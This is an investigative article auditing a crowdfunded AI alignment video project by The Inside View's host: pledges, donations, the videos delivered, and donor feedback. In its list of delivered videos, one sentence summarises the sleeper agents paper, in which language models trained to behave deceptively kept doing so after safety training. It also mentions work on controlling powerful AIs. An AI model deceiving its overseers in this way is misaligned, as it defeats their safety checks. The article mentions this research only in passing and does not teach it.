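# Michaël Trazzi's Manifund project to make 52 AI alignment videos and podcasts: what was promised, paid for and delivered

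## The proposal: 52 videos in a year for $40,000

In early 2024 Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast and YouTube channel The Inside View, asked the public for $40,000 to publish 52 videos and podcast episodes about AI alignment in a year. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Trazzi posted his request on Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals that anyone can read and choose to fund. He eventually raised $15,269.

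### Manifund and The Inside View

To raise money on Manifund, an applicant describes a project in a form, sets a target, a minimum and a deadline, and signs a grant agreement. If donors together offer at least the minimum before the deadline, Manifund pays out. Some of the money comes from ordinary donors and some from regrantors, who get a budget from Manifund to grant at their own discretion. When Manifund announced the regrantor scheme, it compared posting projects to Kickstarter, though Manifund's donors are giving to charity and get no product in return. The money passes through a registered charity, and Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* requires the recipient to agree to spend it only on charitable purposes. Manifund keeps its proposals and finances public, so outsiders can still compare what Trazzi offered with what he later did.

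The Inside View takes its name from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem at hand, and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. Trazzi wanted people to discuss on the show their inside views about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently wrecks its future. The early episodes ranged more widely, covering brain-computer interfaces, NFTs, AI art and how to build a €25,000 machine-learning computer at home. Later ones stayed much closer to AI progress and AI risk.

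By the time of the proposal, Trazzi had interviewed many of the better-known alignment researchers on his podcast, *The Inside View*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, had appeared twice. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had talked for two hours about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, David Krueger of Cambridge and Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had each given long technical interviews. His policy guests included Katja Grace, known for her surveys of what AI researchers expect, and Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development. Some guests thought the worry about AI was overblown. In his notes to one such episode, with the programming-languages researcher Breandan Considine, Trazzi explained that he sometimes invites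 people with different views of the risk to encourage more discussion within the AI community.

### The terms

Trazzi (2024) promised one podcast episode or explainer a week for a year. The podcast episodes would mostly be interviews. He would prepare, record and edit each one and publish a transcript. The explainers would be scripted videos about an idea or a paper. For those he would read alignment papers, write the script, record, edit and upload. He was the only person on the team.

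The money would pay his salary, taxes included. The full $40,000 would also cover travel for in-person interviews and some outside help. With less, he would interview people mostly online.

He set the minimum at $500, which is very low for a $40,000 project, and dealt with everything in between by a sliding rule. The number of videos he owed would fall in line with the share of the money he got. His own example was half the funding, for which he would make 26 videos. Written out, this proportional promise is

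videos owed = 52 × (money raised ÷ $40,000)

or one video for roughly every $769. Trazzi gave no rule for rounding, and at the bottom of the range the formula gives odd results: $500 buys 0.65 of a video. Still, it is a more checkable commitment than a simple pledge to make as many videos as the budget allows. A donor could work out at any moment how many videos the total so far had paid for.

His other regular source of support was Patreon, a site for recurring payments to creators, where he reported receiving about $100 a month from 16 supporters. The full grant equaled about 33 years of that income.

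### The track record he claimed

Trazzi's main evidence that he could keep up a weekly schedule was that, by his count, he had published 49 explainers and podcasts the year before, in 2023.

The podcast's audio feed allows a partial check, and the number there is much lower. Judging by the order of the entries, 22 or 23 are from 2023, depending on which side of New Year the Krueger interview falls. Two are explainers, one on Richard Ngo's post about defining and predicting artificial general intelligence and the other on Paul Christiano's estimates of how likely AI is to end in disaster.

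The remaining 26 or 27 items are probably on YouTube. In his episode notes, Trazzi mentions an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, another AI podcast, and a video called "Scale Is All You Need change my mind". Neither has its own entry in the feed. He also says he was trying to post one video a day in July 2023, which could account for most of the gap even if he missed some days. So 49 is believable as a count of everything he uploaded, but it is about double the number of podcast episodes. The difference matters because a donor who reads "49 video explainers and podcasts" might well picture 49 things like the Nanda interview.

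Explainers were the smaller and newer part of the work. Trazzi had made five by then, with 1,000 to 5,000 views each. He did not say how many came out in 2023, although he introduced the Ngo explainer that year as a new format for him. Even if all five did, they would be about a tenth of the year's output.

For the podcast he reported that most episodes got 500 to 1,000 plays, where a play means a download or someone listening for more than a minute. He singled out three that had done better:

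| Guest | Podcast plays | YouTube views |
|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach, cognitive scientist | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Robert Miles, maker of AI safety videos | 1,300 | 35,000 |
| Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture | 1,200 | 16,000 |

These three interviews have between 12 and 27 times as many YouTube views as podcast plays. Views and plays are different measures (a view can be very short), but it seems clear that the episodes with large audiences found them on YouTube. Trazzi gave no typical YouTube figure for the rest of the interviews. The interviews with Miles and Leahy came before the 2023 run, so the year he offered as proof of his pace produced one of his three most popular episodes.

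### The forecast of 43, and when he wrote it

Alongside the promise of 52 videos, Trazzi wrote that he was on track to publish about 43 explainers and podcasts in 2024, having published five in the past six weeks. That rate over 52 weeks gives 43.3.

The 43 videos Trazzi expected to make at his current pace were nine short of 52 and six fewer than he said he had made in 2023. He was open about this, and the grant could be read as a way to close the gap, since a salary would give him more time. But he did not make that argument himself, so donors had to work out what their money would add. Under the proportional promise, he would owe 43 videos only once he had raised about $33,000. Below that, he was promising fewer videos than he expected to make at his current pace. At half funding, for example, he would owe 26.

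I don't think this makes the offer a bad one.

Someone who keeps up a pace for six weeks without a salary may not be able to sustain it for a year, and a donor could reasonably pay just to keep a show going. In that case, the number of videos is a poor measure of what the donation bought.

Six weeks is also a short period from which to forecast a year. One more video would have put Trazzi on course for exactly 52, and one fewer for about 35. He did not name the five, but the dated episode list gives some idea of what he counted. In the first six weeks of 2024 he released three audio episodes of *The Inside View*: Elmore on 22 January, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish on 27 January and Hubinger on 12 February. The Elmore episode was a second upload, after he deleted the first because of audio problems. The Ladish episode was a re-edited recording of a Twitter conversation from a year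 earlier. If those are among the five, he kept up the pace partly by reusing material he already had.

The proposal is undated, but the best estimate is that he wrote it in the first half of February 2024. He treats 2023 as a finished year, so the text can hardly be older than January 2024. The notes to the Hubinger episode of 12 February link to the Manifund page, and that date is exactly six weeks after New Year's Day, which fits a forecast for 2024 based on "the past 6 weeks". The link alone would be weak evidence, since episode notes can be changed after release, but Manifund's approximate time labels are also consistent with that date. In April 2025 the site marked the first donations as "about 1 year ago", and in late November 2026 it marked the oldest comments under the proposal as "almost 3 years ago".

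### What the promise left open

Trazzi specified the number of videos and the price, but very little else. He set no minimum length, so a short video would count the same as a long one. In the 2023 feed, a conversation with Vincent Weisser about funding alignment research runs about 17 minutes, and the one with Bach runs nearly three hours.

Trazzi also didn't define what counted as a video "about AI Alignment". Most of his interviews would qualify under any definition, but a strict donor might exclude two entries in the 2023 feed: an interview with Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, about the shortage of AI chips, and a retrospective on the podcast itself. The closest Trazzi came to a standard was his description of how he makes explainers, by writing scripts based on papers, but he presented this as his process rather than a requirement for each video. He didn't say whether re-uploads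 or old recordings would count towards the 52.

Trazzi didn't specify when the year would start. The forecast is for calendar 2024, but the promise is only for "a year", which could as easily run from the day the money arrived. He reported his past plays and views in some detail but set no target for future ones, so he could keep the promise in full even if hardly anyone watched the 52 videos.

All of this made volume the easiest thing to deliver and to check. Trazzi seems to have seen that volume could conflict with quality. He named two possible causes of failure in advance. The first was that he might underestimate the time each video needs "for quality/impact" and have to lower his volume goals, and the second was that other personal commitments might take up his time.

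His episode notes show that the first risk was real. He recorded an interview with the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki in June 2022 but didn't release it until July 2023, and admitted that he had procrastinated over the editing. His October 2022 interview with Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, also came out months later. Even his month of daily videos had gaps, which he acknowledged at the time. In these cases, the work after recording held him up. The full $40,000 included money for help with that work. With less funding, he offered to make fewer videos but would still have to finish each one alone.

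## The payment record: how much money came and what it obliged him to make

Trazzi's Manifund profile ends with a list of payments into and out of his account. Four of his projects share that account, including his later documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The table below lists the entries for the 52-video project, with all but the last row in the order the money arrived.

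| Money for the 52-video project | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First seven gifts | $8,022 | $8,022 |
| One more gift | $150 | $8,172 |
| Next nine gifts | $1,256 | $9,428 |
| Match from a Manifund funding round | $331 | $9,759 |
| Gift from the regrantor Ryan Kidd | $4,000 | $13,759 |
| Last gift | $10 | $13,769 |
| Three $500 entries from Trazzi's own account | $1,500 | $15,269 |

So other people gave $13,769, and the $15,269 shown as raised on the project page includes $1,500 that Trazzi directed to himself.

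Three gifts, of $5,000, $4,000 and $1,942, make up almost four fifths of what other people gave. Eleven of the other 17 gifts were for $50 or less. Only a few donors are identifiable. Kunvar Thaman, a listener, announced a $500 gift in the comments under Trazzi's proposal. Emil Wallner, a former guest on the podcast, gave $10, which he had deposited with Manifund as mana, the play money of the prediction market Manifold. Nobody commented to say they had given the $5,000, and that donor remains unknown.

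### Manifund's funding round of August 2024

Some of the smaller gifts, and probably Trazzi's own, came through *EA Community Choice*, a Manifund scheme that gave members of the effective altruism (EA) community money to donate. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Each participant could direct between $100 and $800 in credits to projects that had helped them. An anonymous donor provided $200,000, half for these credits and half for a matching fund. Manifund named The Inside View as an example of a podcast it would love to fund this way.

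Manifund offered $100 in credits to everyone who filled in a short form, plus $100 for each of seven kinds of involvement, such as organising a local group, working full-time on an EA grant or having had a Manifund account before August 2024. The credits were first come, first served.

Manifund then divided the matching fund by a method called quadratic funding, which favours projects with many donors over projects with a few large ones. A project's share is proportional to

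(√gift 1 + √gift 2 + √gift 3 + …)²

A $100 gift from one donor produces a weight of 100, but the same amount split equally among four donors produces a weight of 400. The nine gifts in the table total $1,256. If all of them counted towards the match, their weight was about 7,400, nearly six times what a single donor would have produced with the same money. The project still received a match of only $331, because other projects had far more support. It ranked 31st among the 54 projects on Manifund's list of matches. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, received the most, $24,628.

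Trazzi's profile shows a $600 deposit from "Manifund Bank" at about the time of the round. There is strong evidence that this was a Community Choice credit, though neither he nor Manifund labels it as one. He gave small sums to six projects besides his own, and all six are on the list of matches. In his comment on one of them, the MATS Program, he said he was giving a token amount as a vote in the quadratic funding. The amount of the deposit also fits, since it equals the basic $100 plus five bonuses, and another participant, who co-wrote *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, also received $600. Manifund's record for an unrelated user shows the same pattern, with a $400 "Manifund Bank" deposit followed by eight gifts to projects in the round, totalling exactly $400.

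Ryan Kidd, the regrantor in the table, also had a $600 deposit at about this time, and Manifund's record shows that he soon gave $600, almost half of the $1,256, to Trazzi's video project. If the deposit was also a credit, the anonymous donor behind the round paid for a good part of what looks like a burst of small donations.

### The three $500 entries

Participants could give their credit to their own projects, but Manifund asked them to mention it in a comment. Trazzi left no such comment under the proposal, though the gifts are publicly visible on his profile. The amount is odd, because he had $600 to give away and the list shows him giving $1,600.

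Trazzi most likely meant to give his own project $500 once, and the site recorded the gift three times. He first gave $10 each to MATS and Lightcone, which left him $580. The three $500 entries come next, followed by gifts to four other projects totaling $80. Counting only one $500 gift, the total is exactly the $600 he started with. He may have submitted the form repeatedly, or Manifund's software may have had a fault.

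All three entries seem to have reached him as cash. His first two withdrawals, $8,022 and $150, exactly match the first eight gifts. Manifund then still held $5,587 in gifts from other people to the video project, so his third withdrawal, $6,087, covers those and one of the $500 entries.

The other $1,000 was part of a later withdrawal of $53,510. That amount equals the sum of $52,500 in film donations that he had not yet withdrawn, the last $10 gift to the video project, and two more payments of $500 each.

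The totals are consistent with this. Trazzi has made eight withdrawals from the account, worth $165,756 in total. Other people's gifts to his four projects add up to $164,256, which is $1,500 less.

His balance of −$899 also fits. He received the $600 deposit and two tips worth $101, gave $100 to other people's projects, and was charged for all three $500 gifts to his own:

$600 + $101 − $100 − $1,500 = −$899

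On this reading, Manifund paid out $1,000 that no donor had given, and the shortfall still shows as a negative balance, slightly reduced by the tips. This is arithmetic from a public list, and Manifund may have corrected or explained the matter privately. The figures show no sign of misconduct by Trazzi. He later gave away exactly $80, the amount he would have had left after one $500 gift, which is consistent with him believing he had made only one.

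Unlike the two apparent duplicates, the single $500 may count as outside funding. If it came from the credit, the round's anonymous donor provided the money, even though Trazzi chose where it went. Outside funding would then be $14,269, between the $13,769 that other people gave and the $15,269 on the project page.

### Ryan Kidd's $4,000

Kidd runs MATS, which trains new AI alignment researchers. His $4,000 is the second-largest gift to the video project, but he gave it for the SB 1047 documentary instead. He wrote in a comment under Trazzi's proposal that the money was to cover the documentary's minimal costs, which he put at $15,000.

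Trazzi treated it the same way. When he later accounted for the film's funding, he listed about $119,000 from the film's own Manifund page, $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), and $4,000 from Kidd's regrant "on another project". The donations to the film's page on his transaction list total $118,987, which matches his $119,000 and confirms that Kidd's $4,000, which came through the video project, was separate.

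Kidd probably used the wrong page because of when he gave. His gift is the last entry before the first donation to the film, so the film's page may not have been ready to take money. He later gave the film another $6,000 through its own page.

Both donor and recipient were open about the purpose, and Kidd had no reason to expect videos in return. But the $4,000 counts towards the total on the video project's page. Together with the two apparent duplicates, it makes up about a third of the $15,269, so the total is about 50% higher than the amount Trazzi received for his videos.

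### How many videos he owed

Under the proportional promise, the number of videos Trazzi owed depends on which money counts.

| Money counted | Amount | Videos owed | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the project page | $15,269 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Gifts from other people | $13,769 | 17.9 | 18 |
| Gifts from other people, without Kidd's $4,000 | $9,769 | 12.7 | 13 |
| Only the first eight gifts | $8,172 | 10.6 | 11 |

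The fairest figure is 13 videos. Donors to the video project could reasonably expect videos at the advertised rate, but this excludes Kidd's $4,000, which he had asked to go to a film. Including the one $500 gift backed by credit raises the base to $10,269 and the result to 13.3, which still rounds to 13.

There is something to be said for 11.

Manifund suggested that people in the Community Choice round give according to the value they had already got from a project, rather than what it would do with more money. A listener who followed that advice was thanking Trazzi for old episodes and may not have wanted new ones in return. Trazzi had also changed his request in his August 2024 update, telling donors that any further money would reimburse his travel to the San Francisco Bay Area and let him stay longer to record interviews. The money from the round came with only about four months of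 2024 left, so if the promised year was the calendar year, he had little time to make extra videos.

Still, he never withdrew the original rule. Someone who gave $50 in September would have seen the same promise on the page as someone who gave in February, and the interviews he was travelling to record could have counted towards the total. So the later money should count, though a donor who settled for 11 would not be very lenient.

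The case for 20 is weaker because it takes the page's total at face value, including money for the film and $1,000 that apparently had no donor. The figure of 18 leaves out Trazzi's own entries but still counts Kidd's gift toward what he owed. A strict reader could defend 18 because the promise made no exception for gifts with another purpose. But Trazzi would owe those five extra videos to Kidd, who had asked for something else.

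### Time, spending and other income

The transaction list gives no idea of how long Trazzi worked for the money, and the proposal set no hourly or weekly rate.

At the rates he set for later projects, $9,769 would have paid for roughly five to six and a half weeks of his time. For the film, he had planned to pay himself $15,000 for ten weeks, or $1,500 a week. In August 2025, while raising money for a TikTok channel about AI safety, he agreed with a commenter that $12,400 would fund about six weeks of full-time work, or a little over $2,000 a week. To deliver 13 videos in the time $9,769 would have bought, he would have had to finish at least two a week, including all the reading, recording and editing. That is possible for short, lightly edited videos but would be very hard for researched explainers, so if he made many of those, he was probably working for less than he later charged or paying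 for part of the time himself.

He has published no breakdown of how he spent this grant. The only record is the sequence of withdrawals, which shows when money left Manifund but not what he spent it on. He may have spent some on editors, equipment or the San Francisco trip, or kept it all as pay. He did report costs for other work. He listed the film's main costs, and after a later video about a hunger strike at Google DeepMind, he reported spending about $13,500 on contractors, including $8,000 on editing and $1,500 on scriptwriting.

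It is also unclear what else he was living on. His Patreon income would have added about $1,200 over a year, if it held steady. In 2025 he mentioned paid video work for nonprofit AI safety organisations and contracts with companies for video and machine-learning work, but he did not say how much he earned or whether any of this work overlapped with the project. If it did, that income may have paid for some of the hours that went into the videos. Dividing the grant by the number of videos therefore shows what donors paid per video, which could be well below what each one cost to make.

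## The updates and the published record: what was delivered

Trazzi gave donors one detailed account of his work, in August 2024, about six months after he posted the proposal. By then he had made 23 videos in a burst of daily uploads, plus a few others. His podcast feed lists each episode's date and length, so readers can use it to check the items he also released as audio. The feed has had no new episodes since August 2024.

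### The August 2024 update

In *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, Trazzi (2024) listed his work by month. In March he published "2024: the age of AGI", a video he described as popular. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) In April he edited an interview with Ethan Perez, who leads a research team at Anthropic. In April and May he recorded and edited a series of conversations with an AI therapist. He made the daily uploads in May and June. He reported nothing for July. In August he was finishing an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, which he expected to publish within days.

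This is far from one video a week. If he did post daily, he made almost everything he reported in little more than three weeks. He had also tried posting daily in July 2023, so in each year he seems to have produced a large share of his output in a single burst.

The 23 videos break down as follows.

| Group | Videos | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Paper walkthroughs | The Full Takeoff Model (three episodes); Scaling Monosemanticity; The Case for Ensuring That Powerful AIs Are Controlled; Safety Cases; the sleeper agents paper; the sleeper agents update | 8 |
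| Animated explainers | Four-part series on sleeper agents | 4 |
| Collaboration | Interview with Nathan Labenz, packaged with a crosspost | 1 |
| Other alignment videos | Trazzi's past coding projects on alignment; mental health advice for people working on AI risk; his take on Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness | 3 |
| AI therapist series | Conversations on seven consecutive days | 7 |

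Trazzi himself gave the figures of eight, four and one. He didn't say which videos were the animated explainers, but the four-part series is the only group of four. He also didn't say how many videos were in the therapist series. The other groups add up to 16, and he said he talked to the AI therapist every day for seven days, so one video per day brings the total to exactly 23. Counting the therapist series as one video would give 17, and counting his comparison of different voice services and language models as an eighth video would give 24.

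He dated the therapist series to April and May, but the daily uploads to May and June. Most likely he began recording the conversations before the daily uploads started and released them during that run. One of the models he compared was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May, so he was still working on the series in mid-May.

The seven conversations total 35 minutes of edited footage, about five minutes each, but each counts as one video, just as a two-hour interview would. Three series (the therapist, the takeoff model and the four-part explainer) make up 14 of the 23 videos, so the range of subjects is narrower than the total makes it look. Counting each series as a single work gives 12. The proposal didn't rule out series or short videos, though, and a long paper can be easier to follow in parts.

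The walkthroughs are closer to the core of what Trazzi had offered. In each, he goes through a research paper and comments on it, which takes less preparation than a scripted explainer and so suits a daily schedule. Most of the papers were directly about alignment or safety. One is about keeping powerful AIs from doing serious harm even if they have bad aims. Another is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The sleeper agents paper, by Hubinger and colleagues, describes language models that the researchers trained to behave deceptively and that kept doing so after safety training. Trazzi made six of the 23 videos about that line of research, in addition to his February interview with Hubinger.

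The four animated explainers were a real increase, since he had made only five explainers of any kind before the grant.

### What the podcast feed confirms

Five episodes have come out on the feed since Trazzi posted the proposal, or at about the same time.

| Date in 2024 | Episode | Length | Who did the interviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Evan Hubinger | 52 min | Trazzi |
| 20 February | Emil Wallner | 1 h 43 min | Trazzi |
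| 9 April | Ethan Perez | 36 min | Mikita Balesni and Henry Sleight |
| 17 May | Adam Gleave, with an extra Labenz interview | 2 h 16 min | Labenz, then Trazzi |
| 23 August | Owain Evans | 2 h 16 min | Trazzi |

The three later episodes match the update. Trazzi had claimed only to have edited the Perez interview, and in his episode notes he credits the questions to Balesni, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Sleight, of the Astra Fellowship. The May episode is the collaboration in the list of 23, so including it as a podcast too would count it twice. Most of it repeats a conversation from Labenz's own show, *The Cognitive Revolution*, between Labenz and Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR AI, about weaknesses in GPT-4 and in Go-playing programs. According to the timestamps in Trazzi's notes, his own conversation with Labenz starts after an hour and 37 minutes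 and takes up about the last 39 minutes.

The Evans interview came out when Trazzi had said it would. It is a long conversation with an alignment researcher about two recent papers, with questions from Twitter and a published transcript, and it fits the podcast described in his proposal better than any other item does. One paper measures a language model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and the other tests whether a model can infer a fact that its training data implies but doesn't state.

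From March onward, though, the feed has only two interviews that Trazzi conducted, one full-length and the shorter Labenz conversation. A donor who had liked the 2023 run, which was mostly interviews, got a different show in 2024, with far fewer guests and far more of Trazzi explaining papers.

The feed has only three of the 26 items Trazzi reported from March to August. The source for the other 23 (the March video and all but one of the daily uploads) is his own list. He had some reason to make the list look good, since in the same update he told donors how he would use any further money. But he named the videos on a public page that his donors were likely to read. Inventing them would have been risky and easy to catch because he said they were on a public channel, and nobody has disputed the list in the comments. It is reasonable to believe he made them. The list is weaker evidence of how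 long or polished the videos are, or how much of each is about alignment.

A podcast feed shows that an episode came out, when, and roughly how long it was, so readers don't have to trust the host's count. But an episode's absence from a listing is weak evidence that it was never published. Apple's June 2026 listing leaves out the Perez episode, although it was on Trazzi's own feed page in April 2024 and still in another directory's copy of his feed in April 2026. Listed lengths can also be wrong, as that second directory gives the Evans interview as 135 hours long. A third directory had 52 episodes of Trazzi's podcast in March 2026, and a fourth has 54. The count of 52 covers the show's whole history, so it is unrelated to the 52 videos and podcasts he promised.

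The directories agree that Evans was the last guest. The Cognitive Revolution republished the interview on 16 October 2024 as *Leading Indicators of AI Danger* (2024), with an introduction by Labenz. The feed can't rule out later walkthroughs or explainers that Trazzi put only on YouTube, as he did with most of the May and June videos, but he never reported any to his donors.

### A broad count and a strict count

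How much he delivered depends on what counts as a video about alignment, which Trazzi never defined. The broad count takes everything he published.

| Broad count | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Daily uploads in May and June | +23 | 23 |
| "2024: the age of AGI", Perez and Evans | +3 | 26 |
| Hubinger and Wallner, if February counts | +2 | 28 |

He made half of the 52, or slightly more with the February interviews. The money he raised had committed him to about 13. Counting the Hubinger interview is generous, because it may well be one of the five recent videos he cited in the proposal, and it would be odd to count it both as his track record and as something the grant paid for. The timing is better for the Wallner episode, which came out on 20 February, probably after the proposal went up. But much of it is about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and about running an AI startup, with a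 long argument about AI risk mixed in.

The strict count starts from 26 and takes out crossposts, the therapist series and videos that don't seem to be about alignment.

| Strict count | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from March to August | | 26 |
| AI therapist series | −7 | 19 |
| Gleave crosspost with Labenz interview | −1 | 18 |
| "2024: the age of AGI" and the mental health video | −2 | 16 |

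That is a little under a third of the 52.

The therapist series makes the biggest difference. Trazzi described it as about AI's impact and listed it separately from his "other alignment videos". It contains neither explainers of alignment research nor interviews with anyone who does it, though watching someone talk to a chatbot about their life may tell viewers something about where AI is heading.

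Sixteen is a fair strict count, though some of the other decisions behind it are closer. The crosspost contains 39 minutes of original interview, more than the whole therapist series, and including it would make the count 17. A stricter donor could drop Perez, because other people did the interview. The three episodes on the Full Takeoff Model are about how fast AI could come to automate human work, and Aschenbrenner's essays are largely about the race to build very powerful AI, so neither is alignment in the narrow sense. Excluding those five videos would leave 11, but that seems too harsh for a channel whose stated subject was existential risk from AI, and many alignment researchers would consider the speed of AI progress part of their subject.

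Trazzi had also forecast 43 videos for 2024. He had published five when he wrote the proposal, and the Wallner episode and the 26 from March to August bring the total for the year to 32. That is about three quarters of the forecast and well below the 49 he reported for 2023. To reach 43, he would have needed 11 more in the last four months, fewer than he had made in some two-week periods that spring.

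### San Francisco and the documentary

In the August update, Trazzi said he would fly to San Francisco in September to meet people working full-time on AI safety, get a better idea of which research to cover next, and record interviews in person. He then planned to edit the interviews and make more walkthroughs, explainers, remote interviews and perhaps video adaptations of fiction.

None of the planned interviews has come out on the podcast feed. In September, Trazzi began working on his film about SB 1047 instead, as he later wrote in *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*. The bill had just passed the California legislature, and the governor vetoed it at the end of the month. Trazzi filmed in September and October, the period he had set aside for the San Francisco trip. He may have used some of the conversations planned for the podcast as interviews for the film, but he hasn't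 said so.

He expected the film to be a short detour. In *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi (2024) asked on 28 October for money to make a one-hour feature, which he thought he could finish in six weeks with $55,000. In late November he showed a 65-minute rough cut at The Curve, an AI conference, and he spent December looking for an editor who could take the film further. By February he had seven people working on it full-time, and in April he was waiting for answers from distributors. The *New York Times* and *Wired* were interested, but the film didn't fit their rules. He released a 30-minute version on YouTube and X on 5 May 2025.

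That is exactly 27 weeks after he posted the film proposal, not counting the filming he did before then. Trazzi later said he spent eight or nine months on the film. He would have had to make the remaining alignment videos at the same time, with no other staff. He had warned in the proposal that other commitments might get in the way, and the film occupied him from September until after the promised year had ended.

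### The final report

The full text of the final report on the 52 videos is "closing project". Manifund shows only an approximate date for it, but the order of Trazzi's posts there places it between the film's release on 5 May 2025 and his post-mortem of the film, which was out by 2 August.

Right after it, he posted a final report for the film, which reads "closing the project". He probably closed both pages in one sitting, so the two words may be just a formality. But they don't cover results, major changes from the original proposal or a spending breakdown, which all have headings in a later final report on his video about the hunger strike at Google DeepMind. If those headings come from Manifund's form and the form was the same in mid-2025, he skipped them.

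Trazzi wrote a full account of the film in Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, explaining why it took 27 weeks and $157,000 instead of the planned six weeks and $55,000. Editing cost the most, followed by motion graphics and then music and sound, while his own pay was about 9% of the total. He described hiring a rough-cut editor he didn't keep, redoing work after a change of software, and waiting for more donations before he could hire the people he needed. Next time, he wrote, he would set a realistic budget and timeline, assemble the team first and arrange distribution before filming. The film had far more money and many more donors, so it warranted a longer report. But one paragraph would have been enough to tell the video project's donors how many videos he had made in the end, why he had stopped and how he had spent their money.

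Trazzi asks for this sort of detail when he is the donor. In 2024 he told a man raising money for a YouTube channel on AI governance that the project's goals weren't quantifiable. He suggested naming the planned videos and setting a date by which a certain number of people should have found them valuable. Later he asked the makers of another AI documentary how much they had raised and spent, and how much team members had personally received.

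His next large request, in August 2025, was better in this respect. According to Manifund's *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel*, he wanted to post one to three short clips a day from other people's interviews. He set targets for views and followers, and reported on both after two weeks and again after four. The amount of work still depended on the funding, but he now priced it by the week instead of by the video. He had paid himself for only two months of his work on the film, and had learned from this that he needed to budget for his own salary. He first asked for $40,000 to cover 20 weeks, the same sum he had wanted for a year of weekly videos.

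## What listeners, donors and evaluators said about the value

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the 52-video project itself. The available evidence is a handful of comments under the proposal, a few view counts, and a 2025 study that scored Trazzi's YouTube channel as a whole and his later TikTok clips.

### The comments on the project page

Six people besides Trazzi commented on his project page, and only one expressed any doubts.

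Cameron Holmes gave the most specific account of a benefit. The show had introduced him to AI alignment as an outsider and helped him understand its main concepts. He had followed most of the episodes and explainers, and thought they could help other people enter the field too. He had supported Trazzi on Patreon from the beginning and was considering a donation on Manifund.

Austin Chen of Manifund was more cautious. He gave a token amount to signal interest and help the project past its funding minimum, and said he hadn't listened to much of the show. He liked the guests, the production quality and the fact that Trazzi had kept going for a year. But the YouTube view counts seemed low to him, and he didn't know whether the videos had helped anyone. He wrote that he could imagine wanting to fund the project a lot more with more research or more testimonials like Holmes's.

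Kunvar Thaman then gave $500 and a testimonial. He had listened to many episodes and recommended a fair number of them, and he thought they were especially useful to people early in an AI safety career. He disagreed that production was holding down the view counts, though Chen hadn't said it was, and blamed marketing instead. He suggested that Trazzi ask established podcasters for advice. Thaman may be right about marketing, but long technical interviews with alignment researchers may also have a small audience.

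The other comments add little. Emil Wallner praised the show for making difficult AI topics easy to follow, but he had been a guest twice and hoped to be invited again. A commenter called Dr Waku wrote one approving line. Ryan Kidd wrote only that his money was for the documentary.

Holmes's comment is decent evidence that the show brought at least one newcomer into the subject, but it is much harder to tell how common that was. People who comment on a podcast's funding proposal mostly like the podcast already, and those who gave up on an episode had no reason to comment. None of the commenters said what they would have watched or read without the show.

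A bigger problem is when the comments were written. Holmes, Chen and Thaman all wrote when the proposal was new, and Thaman noted that nearly everything he had heard came out in 2022 and 2023. Wallner's longer comment and Dr Waku's came after the August 2024 update, but neither mentions a paper walkthrough, an animated explainer or any other video from that year. So the page has no feedback on the videos donors ended up paying for, only praise for the show they were being asked to support.

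### How many people watched

Trazzi's August 2024 update has no view counts, though he called "2024: the age of AGI" popular. He later gave figures for other purposes, but they only limit how large the audience could have been.

*Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions* put Trazzi's lifetime YouTube total at 470,000 views in August 2025. The three interviews he had singled out in the proposal already had 86,000 together in early 2024. That leaves at most 384,000 for the 2024 videos and everything else on the channel, including dozens of older interviews, the SB 1047 film and the short clips he was posting in summer 2025.

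A month later he said his interview with Robert Miles was still his second most watched video, so at most one video from 2024 can have overtaken it. He also mentioned a 12-minute video with 40,000 views but didn't name it. It could be "2024: the age of AGI" or equally a video from another year.

The channel had 15,000 subscribers in March 2026, according to the saved copy of Trazzi's Owain Evans page in Longterm Wiki's *Research from Owain Evans and colleagues*. The film and the many short clips he had also published by then may have brought in a lot of those subscribers.

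Trazzi has shared more about other work. In his final report on the hunger strike video, he told donors on Manifund that it had 87,000 views, 900 likes and 2,600 hours of watch time, or a little under two minutes per view. Similar figures for the 2024 videos would have settled Chen's question about their reach, but not his question about whether they helped.

### The study of AI safety YouTubers

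On 12 September 2025, Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They presented it as early work towards a "GiveWell for AI safety", referring to the charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good donations do. Chen wrote in Manifund's copy that he had wanted better estimates of the impact of the work Manifund funds.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, a minute of watching weighted for who is watching and what they take away. The score for a channel is

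(views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Qa is audience quality. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence, more resources or a career still to choose. Qf is message fidelity, or how well a minute of the video gets an important idea across compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. Qm rates, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear.

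Abramovitch took the views and length of every video on each channel from YouTube. He assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video on average, unless the creator sent him actual figures. Costs include unpaid work, valued at what the creator could have charged for it, and any revenue from ads or sponsors is subtracted from the total.

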